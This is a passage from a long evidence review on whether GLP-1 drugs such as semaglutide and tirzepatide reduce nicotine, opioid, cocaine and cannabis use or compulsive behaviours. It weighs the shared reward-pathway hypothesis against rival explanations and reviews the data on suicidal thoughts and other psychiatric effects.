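Some new trials may help. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders*, a review of registered trials, lists a 26-week trial of tirzepatide that is open to people with a BMI of 23 or more and runs until the end of 2028. Its primary outcome is heavy drinking days, again defined by the Danish thresholds of 60 g and 48 g. With 108 participants, it is no larger than the second Copenhagen trial, so it may not include enough people of normal weight to settle the question. The review also lists a 270-person trial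 of semaglutide combined with two other compounds in people with a long history of heavy drinking. That trial excludes people with a BMI of 25 or less, and its primary outcome is a measure of liver scarring, with drinking as a secondary outcome.

Researchers in the UK will test whether Wegovy can reduce alcohol cravings as well as weight, according to Marshall (2026) in *UK study to look at semaglutide for alcohol addiction and obesity*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* that the University of Colorado and its partners are also planning larger trials.

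## Do they reduce the use of nicotine, opioids and other drugs?

The evidence that GLP-1 drugs reduce the use of nicotine, opioids and other drugs is much weaker than the evidence for alcohol. Only one of the three randomized trials in smokers suggested that a GLP-1 drug helps people quit. There is one small pilot for opioids, which measured craving, and one very small trial for cocaine, which found no effect. Animal experiments and health records are more encouraging, but both have problems that only larger trials can resolve.

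### Nicotine

Two of the smoking trials added a GLP-1 drug to standard treatment. In the first, 84 smokers with prediabetes or excess weight received weekly exenatide or a placebo, along with nicotine patches and counseling. According to the protocol, *Exenatide once weekly for smoking cessation*, participants started the injections two weeks before their quit date because exenatide takes about that long to have an effect. According to the review *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists (GLP-1RAs) as treatment for nicotine cessation*, the share of people who had stopped smoking after six weeks of treatment was 19.5 percentage points higher on exenatide, and the probability that it worked better than placebo was 96.5%. People on exenatide also reported weaker urges to smoke. But each group had only 42 people, so the difference is about eight quitters.

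The second trial was three times as large and found no benefit. Its protocol, *Glucagon-like peptide-1 analogues*, describes a 12-week course of dulaglutide or placebo for 255 smokers, who also received counseling and varenicline, a standard stop-smoking pill. Nearly two-thirds had quit by week 12. *Efficacy and Safety of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Agonists for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports that 43% of the dulaglutide group and 41% of the placebo group were not smoking at week 24, and 32% of each group were not smoking after a year. A rough calculation from the week-24 numbers gives a 95% confidence interval from 10 points worse to 14 points better than placebo, so a modest benefit remains possible.

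Varenicline may explain why the trials disagree, because it generally works better than patches alone and so leaves less for a second drug to add. The exenatide result could also be due to chance. *GLP-1 agonists for smoking cessation and post-cessation weight management*, a meta-analysis that searched for trials up to November 2025, found only these two that qualified.

The two trials did have similar results for weight. Most people who stop smoking gain weight, and some smokers don't try to quit because of this. At the end of the exenatide trial, people on the drug weighed 5.6 pounds (2.5 kg) less than people on placebo. In the dulaglutide trial, people on the drug lost 1 kg while those on placebo gained 1.9 kg, according to *The potential role of GLP-1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders*. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* describes reduced weight gain as the most reproducible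 clinical finding on GLP-1 drugs and nicotine. A smoker who wants to quit but dreads gaining weight might therefore have a good reason to take a GLP-1 drug, even if it doesn't affect the urge to smoke.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2026), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Daily Cigarette Use*, tested a GLP-1 drug without any other treatment. Their 24 participants smoked at least five cigarettes a day and were not trying to stop. The design closely followed the team's alcohol trial, with the same nine weeks of low doses and the same payment for delaying use in the laboratory. Participants came in after a night without smoking, and after the delay they could smoke freely for an hour.

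The planned analysis found no significant effect on how long people resisted smoking or how many cigarettes they smoked. The researchers had wanted 36 participants and knew that 24 were too few for that analysis, so they also compared how much each group had changed since before treatment. People on semaglutide cut down by 0.89 cigarettes per session and people on placebo by 0.44. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than half a cigarette per session.

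In daily life, craving fell more on semaglutide, but cigarettes per day fell by similar amounts in both groups. The groups also differed at the start, averaging 18.8 and 12.0 cigarettes a day, as can easily happen with 12 people in each. A full dose might do more, particularly in people who want to quit.

Health records look more favorable, though they are hard to interpret. ACP's *Semaglutide shows promise for smoking cessation* (2024) describes a study of 222,942 smokers with type 2 diabetes who had started a diabetes drug. Those on semaglutide had fewer medical visits with a diagnosis of tobacco use disorder than those on other drugs, and received less of the care that would indicate an attempt to quit. They may have been smoking less, or fewer of them may have asked for help to stop.

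In the study of US veterans, Cai and colleagues found 20% fewer new cases of nicotine use disorder on GLP-1 drugs than on SGLT2 inhibitors, or about 1.6 fewer per 1,000 people over three years. But the diagnosis evidently misses a lot of smoking, since about one in eight of the veterans classed as having no substance use disorder were current smokers.

Liraglutide made rats give themselves less nicotine and return to it less readily after a break. A 140-person trial of exenatide should be more informative about people. According to *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders*, its primary outcome is abstinence confirmed by a biochemical test, and the trial was due to finish in January 2026.

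### Opioids

Opioid use disorder already has effective treatments, including methadone and buprenorphine, which are opioids that act for longer than heroin or fentanyl and prevent withdrawal. *A rapid review of the effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Leach, Marziali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a quarter of American adults with the disorder received medication for it in 2022. Researchers are mainly testing GLP-1 drugs as an addition to these medicines, which does not solve the problem of reaching people who go without them.

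The only randomized result so far comes from a pilot trial of liraglutide in people living at a treatment center. Its protocol, *Ecological momentary assessment and cue-elicited drug craving as primary endpoints*, planned for 40 participants and about three weeks of treatment. Participants rated their craving repeatedly during ordinary days, and also while looking at drug-related cues. *Efficacy of the GLP-1 receptor agonist, semaglutide*, the protocol for the team's next trial, briefly reports that everyday craving was 40% lower on liraglutide than on placebo at all three doses tested.

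That is a large difference, but the pilot couldn't show whether people used fewer opioids, because residents of a treatment center have little chance to use them. The smoking trial is a reason not to assume that opioid use would fall. The 0.6 mg dose also worked as well as the 1.8 mg dose, which is a little odd. The lowest dose may produce the full effect, or something other than the drug may have contributed, such as participants guessing from side effects that they were not on placebo.

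Two semaglutide trials should provide more evidence, but neither appears to have reported results. The larger, led by the Milton S. Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania, is for 200 outpatients on buprenorphine or methadone and measures whether they use illicit opioids, according to DecenTrialz's *Semaglutide Weekly Injection to Reduce Illicit Opioid Use in Adults*. The other is a 12-week pilot at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for 46 people who have recently started buprenorphine, and it mainly measures how strongly they react to drug cues, according to FindATrial's *Semaglutide to support recovery from opioid use disorder*.

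Until then, the evidence about overdoses comes from health records. Leach and colleagues describe three such studies. In one, people with type 2 diabetes and opioid use disorder had a 42–68% lower risk of overdose in the year after starting semaglutide than people who started other diabetes drugs. Another covered about 504,000 people with opioid or alcohol use disorder and found 40% fewer opioid overdoses among those with a prescription for a GLP-1 drug or a related one. Its comparison group had no such prescription, which is a weakness because people who get a diabetes or obesity drug are in contact with a doctor and may have lives that are more stable in other ways.

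In the third study, people aged 65 and over on GLP-1 drugs had a 36% lower risk of opioid-related hospitalization than those on DPP-4 inhibitors, but their risk did not differ significantly from that of people on SGLT2 inhibitors. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and All-Cause Overdose Risk in Veterans* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Among veterans with diabetes and opioid use disorder, the risk of any overdose was 75% lower on semaglutide or tirzepatide than on SGLT2 inhibitors, and 68% lower than on insulin. It did not differ significantly from the risk on metformin, sulfonylureas or DPP-4 inhibitors.

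If GLP-1 drugs prevent overdoses, they should appear to do so whichever diabetes drug they are compared with, unless that drug also prevents overdoses. Results that vary with the comparison drug suggest that the groups differed in other ways. But the numbers were small, so chance could account for much of the disagreement. For example, the veterans' comparison with DPP-4 inhibitors is compatible with anything from half the risk of overdose to nearly three times the risk.

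Cai and colleagues also looked at veterans who already had a substance use disorder. Drug overdoses were 39% less common among those on GLP-1 drugs, or about 1.5 fewer per 1,000 people over three years. This isn't conclusive, because the study used the same health system and again compared GLP-1 drugs with SGLT2 inhibitors.

Experiments on relapse in rodents are more consistent. Typically, a rat learns to lick a spout or press a lever for an opioid. Researchers then withhold the drug until the rat mostly stops trying to get it. They then present a cue linked to the drug, cause stress or give a small dose of the drug, and count how often the rat tries to get more. In one such experiment, liraglutide reduced heroin seeking after all three triggers. Leach and colleagues found nine rodent studies of opioids, eight of which reported that a GLP-1 drug reduced opioid seeking or use.

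The effects varied by sex and dose. With fentanyl, liraglutide reduced male rats' response to both the cue and the drug, but in female rats it reduced only the response to the drug. In another experiment, gradually raising the dose to 0.3 mg per kilogram reduced heroin seeking, but raising it further to 0.6 mg did not. This is some evidence that sickness alone doesn't explain the reduction, since a higher dose should make the rats sicker.

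The ninth study found no effect of exendin-4 on opioid reward, intake or withdrawal in mice. Leach and colleagues suggest that the researchers used too low a dose and tested the mice too soon after the injection. This explanation is not very convincing. The mice received 3.2 or 10 micrograms per kilogram half an hour before the tests, while in rats exendin-4 reduced oxycodone seeking at 3 micrograms per kilogram or less after only ten minutes. Mice often need higher doses than rats for their size, but perhaps the effect also depends on the species or the test.

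### Cocaine and other stimulants

No medicine is approved for stimulant addiction, so even a modest effect would be valuable. The one randomized trial found that exenatide made no difference to how much cocaine people took or how much they craved it. Its 13 participants, 12 of them men, had cocaine use disorder and were not seeking treatment. Each received exenatide on one occasion and a placebo on another, and three hours later could give themselves cocaine in the laboratory. However, one dose of a short-acting drug is a poor test of what months of semaglutide might do.

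*Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists in Cocaine Use Disorder* describes the other human evidence. In a pilot study without a placebo, three people took weekly exenatide for six weeks. One stopped using cocaine and craved it less, and the other two kept using it. Two case reports describe people who improved after starting semaglutide for metabolic reasons. One was a 54-year-old man with a 15-year history of cocaine use disorder. Doctors are more likely to write up patients who improve than those who don't, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often patients improve.

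Leach and colleagues found five rodent studies, and in all of them a GLP-1 drug reduced cocaine seeking, at least at some doses. All five used only males. In the only one that tested long-term cocaine use, exendin-4 reduced cocaine taking at first but had no significant effect in the long term, which is discouraging for a treatment that people would have to take for months. Leach and colleagues also searched for studies of amphetamine and methamphetamine but found none.

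### Cannabis and addiction in general

Researchers have barely studied whether GLP-1 drugs reduce cannabis use. In the trial of semaglutide pills for alcohol use disorder, participants also used cannabis on fewer days, according to CED Clinic's *Oral Semaglutide for Alcohol Use Disorder*, but this was an exploratory result. Among the veterans, new cases of cannabis use disorder were 14% less common in those taking GLP-1 drugs.

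Cai and colleagues found a lower risk for every group of substances they examined. The drugs may have a broad effect on addiction, or the people who got them may have been less prone to addiction to begin with. To check for such bias, the researchers looked at outcomes that GLP-1 drugs should not affect, such as headaches, an enlarged prostate and uptake of a vaccine. They found no differences, which is evidence against the groups differing in general health or medical care. The groups could still have differed in their risk of addiction, for example if doctors hesitated to prescribe injections to patients whose drug use already worried them.

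In *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor activation and mental health*, Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2026) studied genes to avoid bias from who gets a prescription. Some variants near the gene for the GLP-1 receptor are linked to a lower body mass index, and people inherit them more or less at random. These variants were also linked to a lower risk of substance use disorders. But the analysis used only two variants, and the result was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten outcomes.

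### Gambling, shopping and other compulsive behavior

Evidence about gambling and shopping consists mostly of self-reports from people on GLP-1 drugs, often posted online. Arillotta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential impact of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, analyzed social media posts for reports of changes in these behaviors. Such posts are useful for finding effects that nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor guide to how common the effects are, because people choose whether to post.

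Quddos and colleagues searched about 68,000 Reddit posts and found 1,580 mentions of alcohol, 71% of which described less craving or desire to drink, according to the review *GLP-1 Analogues in the Neurobiology of Addiction*. People who notice a change may be more likely to post, which could greatly inflate that percentage. For example, if only 50 out of 1,000 people on a drug noticed a change, half of them posted about it, and 1% of the other 950 posted that nothing happened, there would be about 25 posts reporting a change and 10 reporting none. About 71% of the posts would then describe an effect that only 5% of users noticed. The true figure for alcohol is probably much higher than 5%, since 44% of drinkers in the Brown University survey said they drank less. There is no comparable survey for gambling or shopping.

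Expectation is another problem, because someone who has read that Ozempic stops compulsive shopping may credit the drug after a month of spending less. Some anecdotes also describe the opposite effect. Paul Ford's synthesizer buying increased sharply after Mounjaro had quieted his food noise.

### The evidence by substance

The last column gives a rough judgment of how confident one can be that GLP-1 drugs help. Alcohol is there for comparison.

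| Substance or behavior | Best available design | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Several small randomized trials | Less heavy drinking in people with obesity | Moderate |
| Nicotine | Three randomized trials | One found more quitting, two found no clear benefit; less weight gain after quitting | Low for quitting, moderate for weight |
| Opioids | One randomized pilot | 40% less craving; effect on use unknown | Low |
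| Cocaine | One randomized trial of a single dose in 13 people | No effect | Very low |
| Cannabis | Health records | 14% fewer new diagnoses | Very low |
| Gambling and shopping | Social media posts | Some people report a change | Very low |

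## Do food and addictive drugs share a pathway that GLP-1 acts on?

The usual explanation for how a satiety signal could affect smoking or heroin use is that food and addictive drugs depend on the same reward circuit. According to this shared-pathway hypothesis, food, alcohol, nicotine, cocaine and opioids are appealing partly because they make the mesolimbic pathway release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The hypothesis is that activating GLP-1 receptors weakens this response, so people and animals pursue all of these things less. This is at least anatomically possible. The review *Revisiting food addiction in the era of GLP-1–based obesity pharmacotherapy* notes that brainstem neurons that make GLP-1 extend to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), where the pathway begins.

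A drug could reduce both eating and drinking alcohol by separate routes, so a drop in both is not by itself evidence of a shared pathway. If food and addictive drugs do share a pathway that GLP-1 acts on, GLP-1 drugs should also reduce the appeal of addictive substances that contain no calories. They should do so at doses that don't make animals sick, and when researchers inject them only into the reward circuit. Researchers have tested all three predictions, but almost entirely in rodents.

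### Drug-evoked dopamine

Egecioglu, Engel and Jerlhag (2013), in *The Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 Analogue, Exendin-4, Attenuates the Rewarding Properties*, measured dopamine through a thin probe in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Amphetamine and cocaine both raised it sharply. Injecting exendin-4 ten minutes before the stimulant made the rise smaller, although dopamine still rose above its level in untreated mice. Exendin-4 alone did not change dopamine.

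The team also tested place preference. For four days, mice received a stimulant in the half of a box they had liked less, and salt solution in the other half. When they could later move freely between the halves, they spent more time on the stimulant side than before. An injection of exendin-4 just before this test weakened the preference. The mice got no stimulant that day, so exendin-4 can't have worked by dulling a high. It made the side they associated with the drug less attractive, which is closer to reducing wanting than reducing liking.

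Egecioglu and colleagues argue that a dose with no effect on baseline dopamine should not cause anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure or interest. That goes further than their evidence. Baseline dopamine is the level in a mouse when nothing much is happening to it, and rewards raise dopamine above that level. The experiment did not measure the rise that food or company produces, which could change even if the baseline does not.

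Another mouse study gives a reason to doubt it. *Glucose-Dependent Insulinotropic Polypeptide Receptors Are Expressed in the Lateral Septum* reports that drugs acting on either the GLP-1 or the GIP receptor reduced cocaine's effect on dopamine in the lateral septum. They also reduced the dopamine released there by electrical stimulation, so the effect is not specific to addictive drugs, at least in that region.

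Jerlhag's group in Gothenburg has since run similar experiments with tirzepatide. Edvardsson, Adermark and colleagues (2026), in *Tirzepatide reduces alcohol drinking and relapse-like behaviours in rodents*, found that the drug reduced the dopamine response to alcohol even when they pumped the alcohol directly into the nucleus accumbens. They also taught mice to associate one side of a box and a smell with alcohol, then kept them away from both for two weeks. Untreated mice still preferred the alcohol side afterwards, but tirzepatide weakened this preference.

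In *Tirzepatide attenuates mesolimbic cocaine-evoked dopamine levels and reduces cocaine taking*, Edvardsson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let male rats press a lever to receive cocaine through a tube in a vein. Rats on tirzepatide took less cocaine and gave up sooner as the number of presses per dose increased. This test is particularly useful because intravenous cocaine has no calories and never passes through the stomach.

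Much, but not all, of the dopamine evidence comes from this one group. The review *Can GLP-1 Be a Target for Reward System Related Disorders?* describes work by Sørensen and colleagues, who also found that exendin-4 reduced the dopamine that cocaine releases in mice. Another review, *Neuroendocrinology meets addiction*, reports the same for nicotine.

### Injections into the brain

Experiments on the VTA give better evidence of where the effect arises. *Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists in Cocaine Use Disorder* reports that injecting exendin-4 into the VTA of rats reduced cocaine taking, and reducing the number of GLP-1 receptors there increased it. The second result suggests that the brain's own GLP-1 normally limits cocaine use slightly.

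In another experiment, rats received very low doses of exendin-4 outside the brain, 0.1 or 0.2 micrograms per kilogram. They sought cocaine less, but their chow intake and meal patterns didn't change. Blocking GLP-1 receptors in the VTA weakened the effect on cocaine seeking. This suggests that exendin-4 can reduce drug seeking through the reward circuit without reducing ordinary eating.

Alcohol gave a similar result. *GLP-1 Analogues in the Neurobiology of Addiction* describes a study by Shirazi and colleagues in which exendin-4 or GLP-1, given either in the body or in the VTA, made rats drink less alcohol without changing their food or water intake. The effect was larger in rats that drank a lot of alcohol.

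These results may not carry over fully to semaglutide. Exendin-4 enters the brain readily, whereas semaglutide may affect the VTA only through other neurons. If so, injecting a drug directly into the VTA poorly mimics a weekly injection under the skin. Tirzepatide may also act at a different site. Edvardsson, Adermark and colleagues recorded from several reward-related regions, including the nucleus accumbens, and saw a change only in the lateral septum.

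### Opioids and other exceptions

The mouse study that found no effect of a GLP-1 drug on opioid reward is a serious problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, because opioids also raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Treatment Does Not Reduce Abuse-Related Effects* (2019), Bornebusch, Fink-Jensen and colleagues let mice poke their noses into a hole to receive remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, through a vein. Exendin-4 did not reduce how much they took, and may have slightly increased it. It also did not weaken their preference for a place where they had received morphine.

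Leach and colleagues' explanation, that the dose was too low and the tests came too soon, now looks even weaker. Both doses made mice drink less alcohol in the same equipment, with the same batch of exendin-4 and the same half-hour wait.

Bornebusch and colleagues suggest that GLP-1 drugs weaken only those rewards that depend on the dopamine D1 receptor. Mice without D1 receptors don't learn to take cocaine and drink much less alcohol, but they take remifentanil normally. Later experiments in rats make this explanation less convincing, because GLP-1 drugs reduced heroin, fentanyl and oxycodone use. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists for the treatment of opioid use disorders* describes one experiment in which injecting exendin-4 into the nucleus accumbens was enough to reduce oxycodone taking. Mice and rats may differ, or remifentanil may be unusual because it acts so fast.

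There are other exceptions. *GLP-1 agonist liraglutide decreases operant methamphetamine intake in rats* reports that liraglutide reduced intake in rats with short daily access to methamphetamine but not in rats with extended access. Rats with extended access usually escalate their use, so they are the better model of addiction. *An Overview of Appetite-Regulatory Peptides in Addiction Processes* mentions an experiment in which exendin-4 reduced rats' everyday drinking but not their relapse after a period without alcohol. The pathway may matter more for casual use than for established addiction, although other experiments found less relapse.

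### Alexander's conjecture

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, speculates that a satiety signal might affect cocaine cravings because the part of the reward system that addictive drugs exploit originally served food, or mostly food. An animal that is full has little use for cravings, so a satiety signal could have evolved to turn down this whole part of the system. Cravings for addictive drugs, which arrived much later, would then weaken somewhat too.

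Alexander supports this with Skibicka's 2013 review of experiments on the VTA. When rats that were already full could choose between high-fat food and plain chow, exendin-4 made them eat less of the high-fat food and more of the chow. Reduced hunger can't explain why they ate more chow. *On the Pleiotropic Actions of Glucagon-like Peptide-1* reports that GLP-1 in the VTA reduced bingeing during a short daily session but didn't reduce eating over the other 23 hours. Both results fit a system that controls how strongly animals are drawn to very tempting food. They can't show what the system originally evolved for, but the shared-pathway hypothesis doesn't depend on that.

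Alexander also claims that GLP-1 drugs spare "wholesome rewards" such as a job well done or a child's smile. He contrasts GLP-1 drugs with haloperidol, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors and, at high enough doses, leaves people unwilling to do anything. To explain the difference, he suggests that wholesome rewards may depend partly on another system, perhaps oxytocin, or that GLP-1 drugs may cut off only extreme levels of reward that ordinary life never reaches.

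Alexander gives no measurements to support the claim, which is too broad as stated. Dinner is an ordinary pleasure, and GLP-1 drugs clearly make people want it less. In mouse experiments, orforglipron and danuglipron lowered dopamine during eating, but semaglutide raised it. Alexander notes that mouse studies hint at lower libido, while human studies do not. Nobody on these drugs resembles a patient on too much haloperidol, so a general collapse of motivation is not the issue. The rodent experiments can't rule out a milder loss, because they mostly use food, sugar or movement for comparison instead of play or company.

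### Calories, nausea and other rivals

Alcohol contains about 7 calories per gram, so five standard US drinks contain nearly 500. Someone who feels full may want beer less for the same reason they want bread less. This would explain why the human evidence is best for alcohol, and why Bornebusch and colleagues' mice cut down on alcohol but not remifentanil. But calories can't explain the fall in intravenous cocaine use, or why Shirazi and colleagues' rats drank less alcohol but ate as much as before. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a strong need lowers the value of unrelated rewards, so a false signal of fullness should, if anything, make cocaine slightly more attractive.

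Nausea is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because it could put people off alcohol, cigarettes and almost anything else. Egecioglu and colleagues acknowledge that a dose similar to theirs made animals avoid a flavor in another study. But rodents that feel sick tend to eat clay, and tirzepatide did not make mice eat more of it, even though they ate less food. The rats on very low doses of exendin-4 are better evidence against nausea, because they ate their usual amount of chow, which sick rats probably would not do. The mice that kept taking the opioid remifentanil were on about four times Egecioglu and colleagues' dose. If sickness made animals lose interest in drugs, these mice should have lost interest in remifentanil too.

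Slower stomach emptying could weaken the effect of alcohol in particular, because most alcohol enters the blood from the small intestine. A drink that takes effect late and gradually may be less rewarding, which might help explain why people on semaglutide have fewer drinks at a time. The delay might equally lead them to drink more while they wait for the effect. Slower emptying doesn't affect the absorption of smoked nicotine or intravenous cocaine, and it can't explain the weaker dopamine response to alcohol that researchers delivered directly to the brain.

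People who lose weight may also change their habits to protect their progress. This could account for part of the difference in health records, and for the link between weight loss and reduced drinking in the second Copenhagen trial. It doesn't fit Schacht's trial, in which heavy drinking fell without a clear difference in weight, or the animal studies in which animals respond within an hour of their first dose.

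Participants who guess their treatment are a problem in the human trials, but guessing can't explain anything a rat does.

So no rival explanation accounts for the rodent results as a whole, while the shared pathway explains most of them. In humans, though, several rival explanations could apply to the same person, and together they could account for much of the reduction in drinking without any change in how the brain responds to alcohol.

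### The comparison with naltrexone

Alexander's other example of a drug that reduces several cravings is naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. Drinking alcohol makes the brain release its own opioids, which contribute to the pleasure of drinking and to the release of dopamine, so blocking their receptors makes alcohol less rewarding. Yang and colleagues note that naltrexone combined with bupropion, an antidepressant, is a treatment for obesity and has also helped people with a substance use disorder, though it is hard to know how much naltrexone contributes to these effects.

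Naltrexone counters heroin by occupying the receptors heroin acts on, so its effect is not evidence of a general craving system. GLP-1 drugs don't occupy those receptors. When Bornebusch and colleagues tested both kinds of drug in morphine-dependent mice, naltrexone set off withdrawal but the GLP-1 drug exendin-4 did not.

Naltrexone therefore supports part of Alexander's argument by showing that a drug can weaken more than one craving without the effects of too much haloperidol. It doesn't show that GLP-1 drugs work the same way. The drugs act on different receptors, and their effects may or may not converge on the same dopamine neurons. A trial that gave people naltrexone, semaglutide, both or neither could help test this. If both drugs reduced drinking through the same step, combining them should help less than their separate effects would suggest.

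### Genetic evidence

Genetic studies avoid the problems of nausea and guessing, since hardly anyone knows which variants they carry. Yang and colleagues used Mendelian randomization to test whether variants that mimic a drug's effect on weight or blood sugar are also associated with less addiction.

Reitz, Rosoff and colleagues (2025), in *Genetically modeled GLP1R and GIPR agonism reduce binge drinking and alcohol-associated phenotypes*, studied variants in and around the genes for the GLP-1 and GIP receptors. Variants that lowered body mass index (BMI) were associated with less binge drinking, but not with fewer drinks per week. The estimate in a second dataset was less than a third as large. The same variants were associated with less liking for fatty food and more for vegetarian food. Reitz and colleagues found no link to tobacco, cannabis or opioid use disorder. They conclude that the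 effect on alcohol probably comes from appetite and metabolism, not from the dopamine reward system.

That would count against a shared pathway, but the study is a weak test of it. The link between lower BMI and binge drinking came from variants near the GIP receptor gene, not the GLP-1 receptor gene. The BMI-lowering variants near the GLP-1 receptor gene showed no link to food preferences, which GLP-1 drugs seem to change. If the analysis can't detect an effect on food preferences, its failure to find one on tobacco use is weak evidence that the drugs have none.

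The variants near the GIP receptor gene may not mimic a drug's effects either. In people of East Asian ancestry, the variants that lowered BMI were associated with more than twice the odds of type 2 diabetes, whereas tirzepatide treats diabetes. Some of the evidence does support a role for the GLP-1 receptor itself. In both datasets, variants near its gene that lowered long-term blood sugar were associated with a lower risk of the most harmful drinking pattern.

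Yang and colleagues found a more favorable result for substance use disorders in general. The link between the variants and these disorders was stronger than they would expect from lower BMI alone, and a similar link to substance abuse and alcohol dependence appeared in a separate Finnish dataset. The same variants were associated with more positive emotion and greater life satisfaction, which is mild evidence against a general dulling of reward. But both variants lie outside the GLP-1 receptor gene, and other genes are closer to them. A variant inside the gene that is known to alter the receptor showed little association with substance use disorders. That variant affects blood sugar but hardly affects BMI, so it may not reproduce the drugs' effects in the brain.

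Both studies also concern small, lifelong differences. A drug that activates the receptor far more strongly, starting in middle age, could have effects that would not show up in studies of common variants.

### How far the evidence reaches in people

A shared pathway is well supported in rodents, with opioids as a partial exception, but nobody has established it in people. The best human evidence is for alcohol, but the rival explanations also fit alcohol best. Trials on cocaine and nicotine can better distinguish between the hypotheses, and they have mostly found little or no effect. The most encouraging human result for a substance without calories is a 40% fall in opioid craving on liraglutide, in one small pilot.

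Brain scans have not settled the question, since exenatide's effect on the brain's response to alcohol cues did not correlate with drinking. Even for food, *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* describes the human evidence as "largely indirect", because neither a brain's response to a cue nor a report of craving measures wanting alone.

A more direct test would use positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which can estimate dopamine release in a living person. Researchers could inject volunteers with a small dose of amphetamine and measure the rise in dopamine, before and after several months of semaglutide or placebo. In the semaglutide group, the rise should shrink if GLP-1 drugs act on a shared pathway, but stay about the same if people drink less only because they feel full or their stomachs empty slowly.

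## Do the drugs blunt pleasure or harm mental health?

GLP-1 drugs don't seem to cause depression or suicidal thoughts in most people, but it is much less clear whether they dull pleasure or motivation. The worry is reasonable because an earlier appetite drug, rimonabant, left the market over serious psychiatric side effects, as Yang and colleagues note. Rimonabant reduced hunger by blocking the cannabinoid receptor through which cannabis makes people hungry. Among other obesity drugs that act on the brain, phentermine combined with topiramate increases depression and anxiety, while naltrexone combined with bupropion improves depression.

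Suicidal thoughts, depression and anhedonia often occur together, but a drug could cause one without the others. For example, someone can lose interest in their hobbies without feeling sad. Researchers have looked for suicidal thoughts in more than 100,000 trial participants, but the evidence on anhedonia comes mostly from a few patients and from what people say online.

### Suicidal thoughts

In July 2023, regulators in Europe and the US began investigating whether GLP-1 drugs were linked to suicidal thoughts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was examining about 150 reports of thoughts of suicide or self-injury, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal thoughts*. That year, Reuters found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behavior since 2010 in the FDA's side-effect database, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of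 suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*.

Some people would have had these thoughts without the drug, so the counts alone can't show that it caused them. Researchers therefore often calculate a reporting odds ratio. For depression, for example, they divide the number of reports about a drug that mention depression by the number that don't, then divide the result by the same figure for other drugs. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Alanazi and Alanazi, 2026) cites an analysis of the FDA's database that found ratios for semaglutide of 1.87 for depression and 1.73 for suicide or self-injury.

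The database contains only reports of problems, not the number of people who took each drug without any, so this result doesn't mean that semaglutide raises the risk of depression by 87%. Suppose two drugs have a million users each, and 100 users of each drug report depression. If users of the first drug also send in 5,000 reports of other problems, and users of the second send in 10,000, the first drug has a reporting odds ratio of 2 compared with the second, although the same share of users reported depression.

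Publicity can also raise the ratio, because people are more likely to report a side effect they have read about. The mix of patients can raise it too, since people with severe obesity are already more prone to depression. The ratio can also be too low, because the many reports of nausea from GLP-1 drugs could hide a real effect on mood. A raised ratio is therefore a reason to investigate with trials and cohort studies, which are better at testing whether the drug is responsible.

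The FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials totaling 107,910 participants. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis among people taking GLP-1 drugs. It also used insurance claims to compare about 1.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with about 1.1 million who started an SGLT2 inhibitor. Intentional self-harm was no more common in the GLP-1 group.

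In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior from the labels of Wegovy, Zepbound and Saxenda (liraglutide for weight loss). The warning, prompted by reports about older weight-loss drugs, had been on the labels since the drugs were approved. The FDA still advises patients to tell their doctor about new or worsening depression, suicidal thoughts or unusual changes in mood.

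The European regulator had reached a similar conclusion almost two years earlier. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) states that the evidence did not support a causal link and that the drugs' product information did not need to change. Manufacturers had to keep monitoring the issue. The review covered semaglutide, liraglutide and three older drugs, but not tirzepatide.

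Suicide deaths are too rare to study in most trials, so the best evidence comes from large cohorts. The American College of Physicians (2024) describes a study that compared people starting GLP-1 drugs with people starting SGLT2 inhibitors. Over an average of two and a half years, 77 people in the first group and 71 in the second died by suicide. After adjustment, the rates were 0.23 and 0.18 deaths per 1,000 people per year, a difference of one death for every 20,000 people treated for a year. The confidence interval runs from slightly fewer deaths on GLP-1 drugs to about one extra death per 6,000 people a year. The result makes a large increase unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

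Smaller cohort studies disagree widely. *Neuropsychiatric Outcomes Associated with GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Lubo, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of adults with overweight or obesity. The observational studies' estimates ranged from a 73% lower risk to about twice the risk for suicidal thoughts and behavior, and from a 37% lower risk to almost three times the risk for depression. The studies used different comparison drugs and different definitions of depression, and doctors may have considered a patient's mood when choosing a drug. Lubo and colleagues found no consistent harm, but rated the certainty of the evidence low for depression and very low for suicidal thoughts and behavior.

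### Depression in the weight-loss trials

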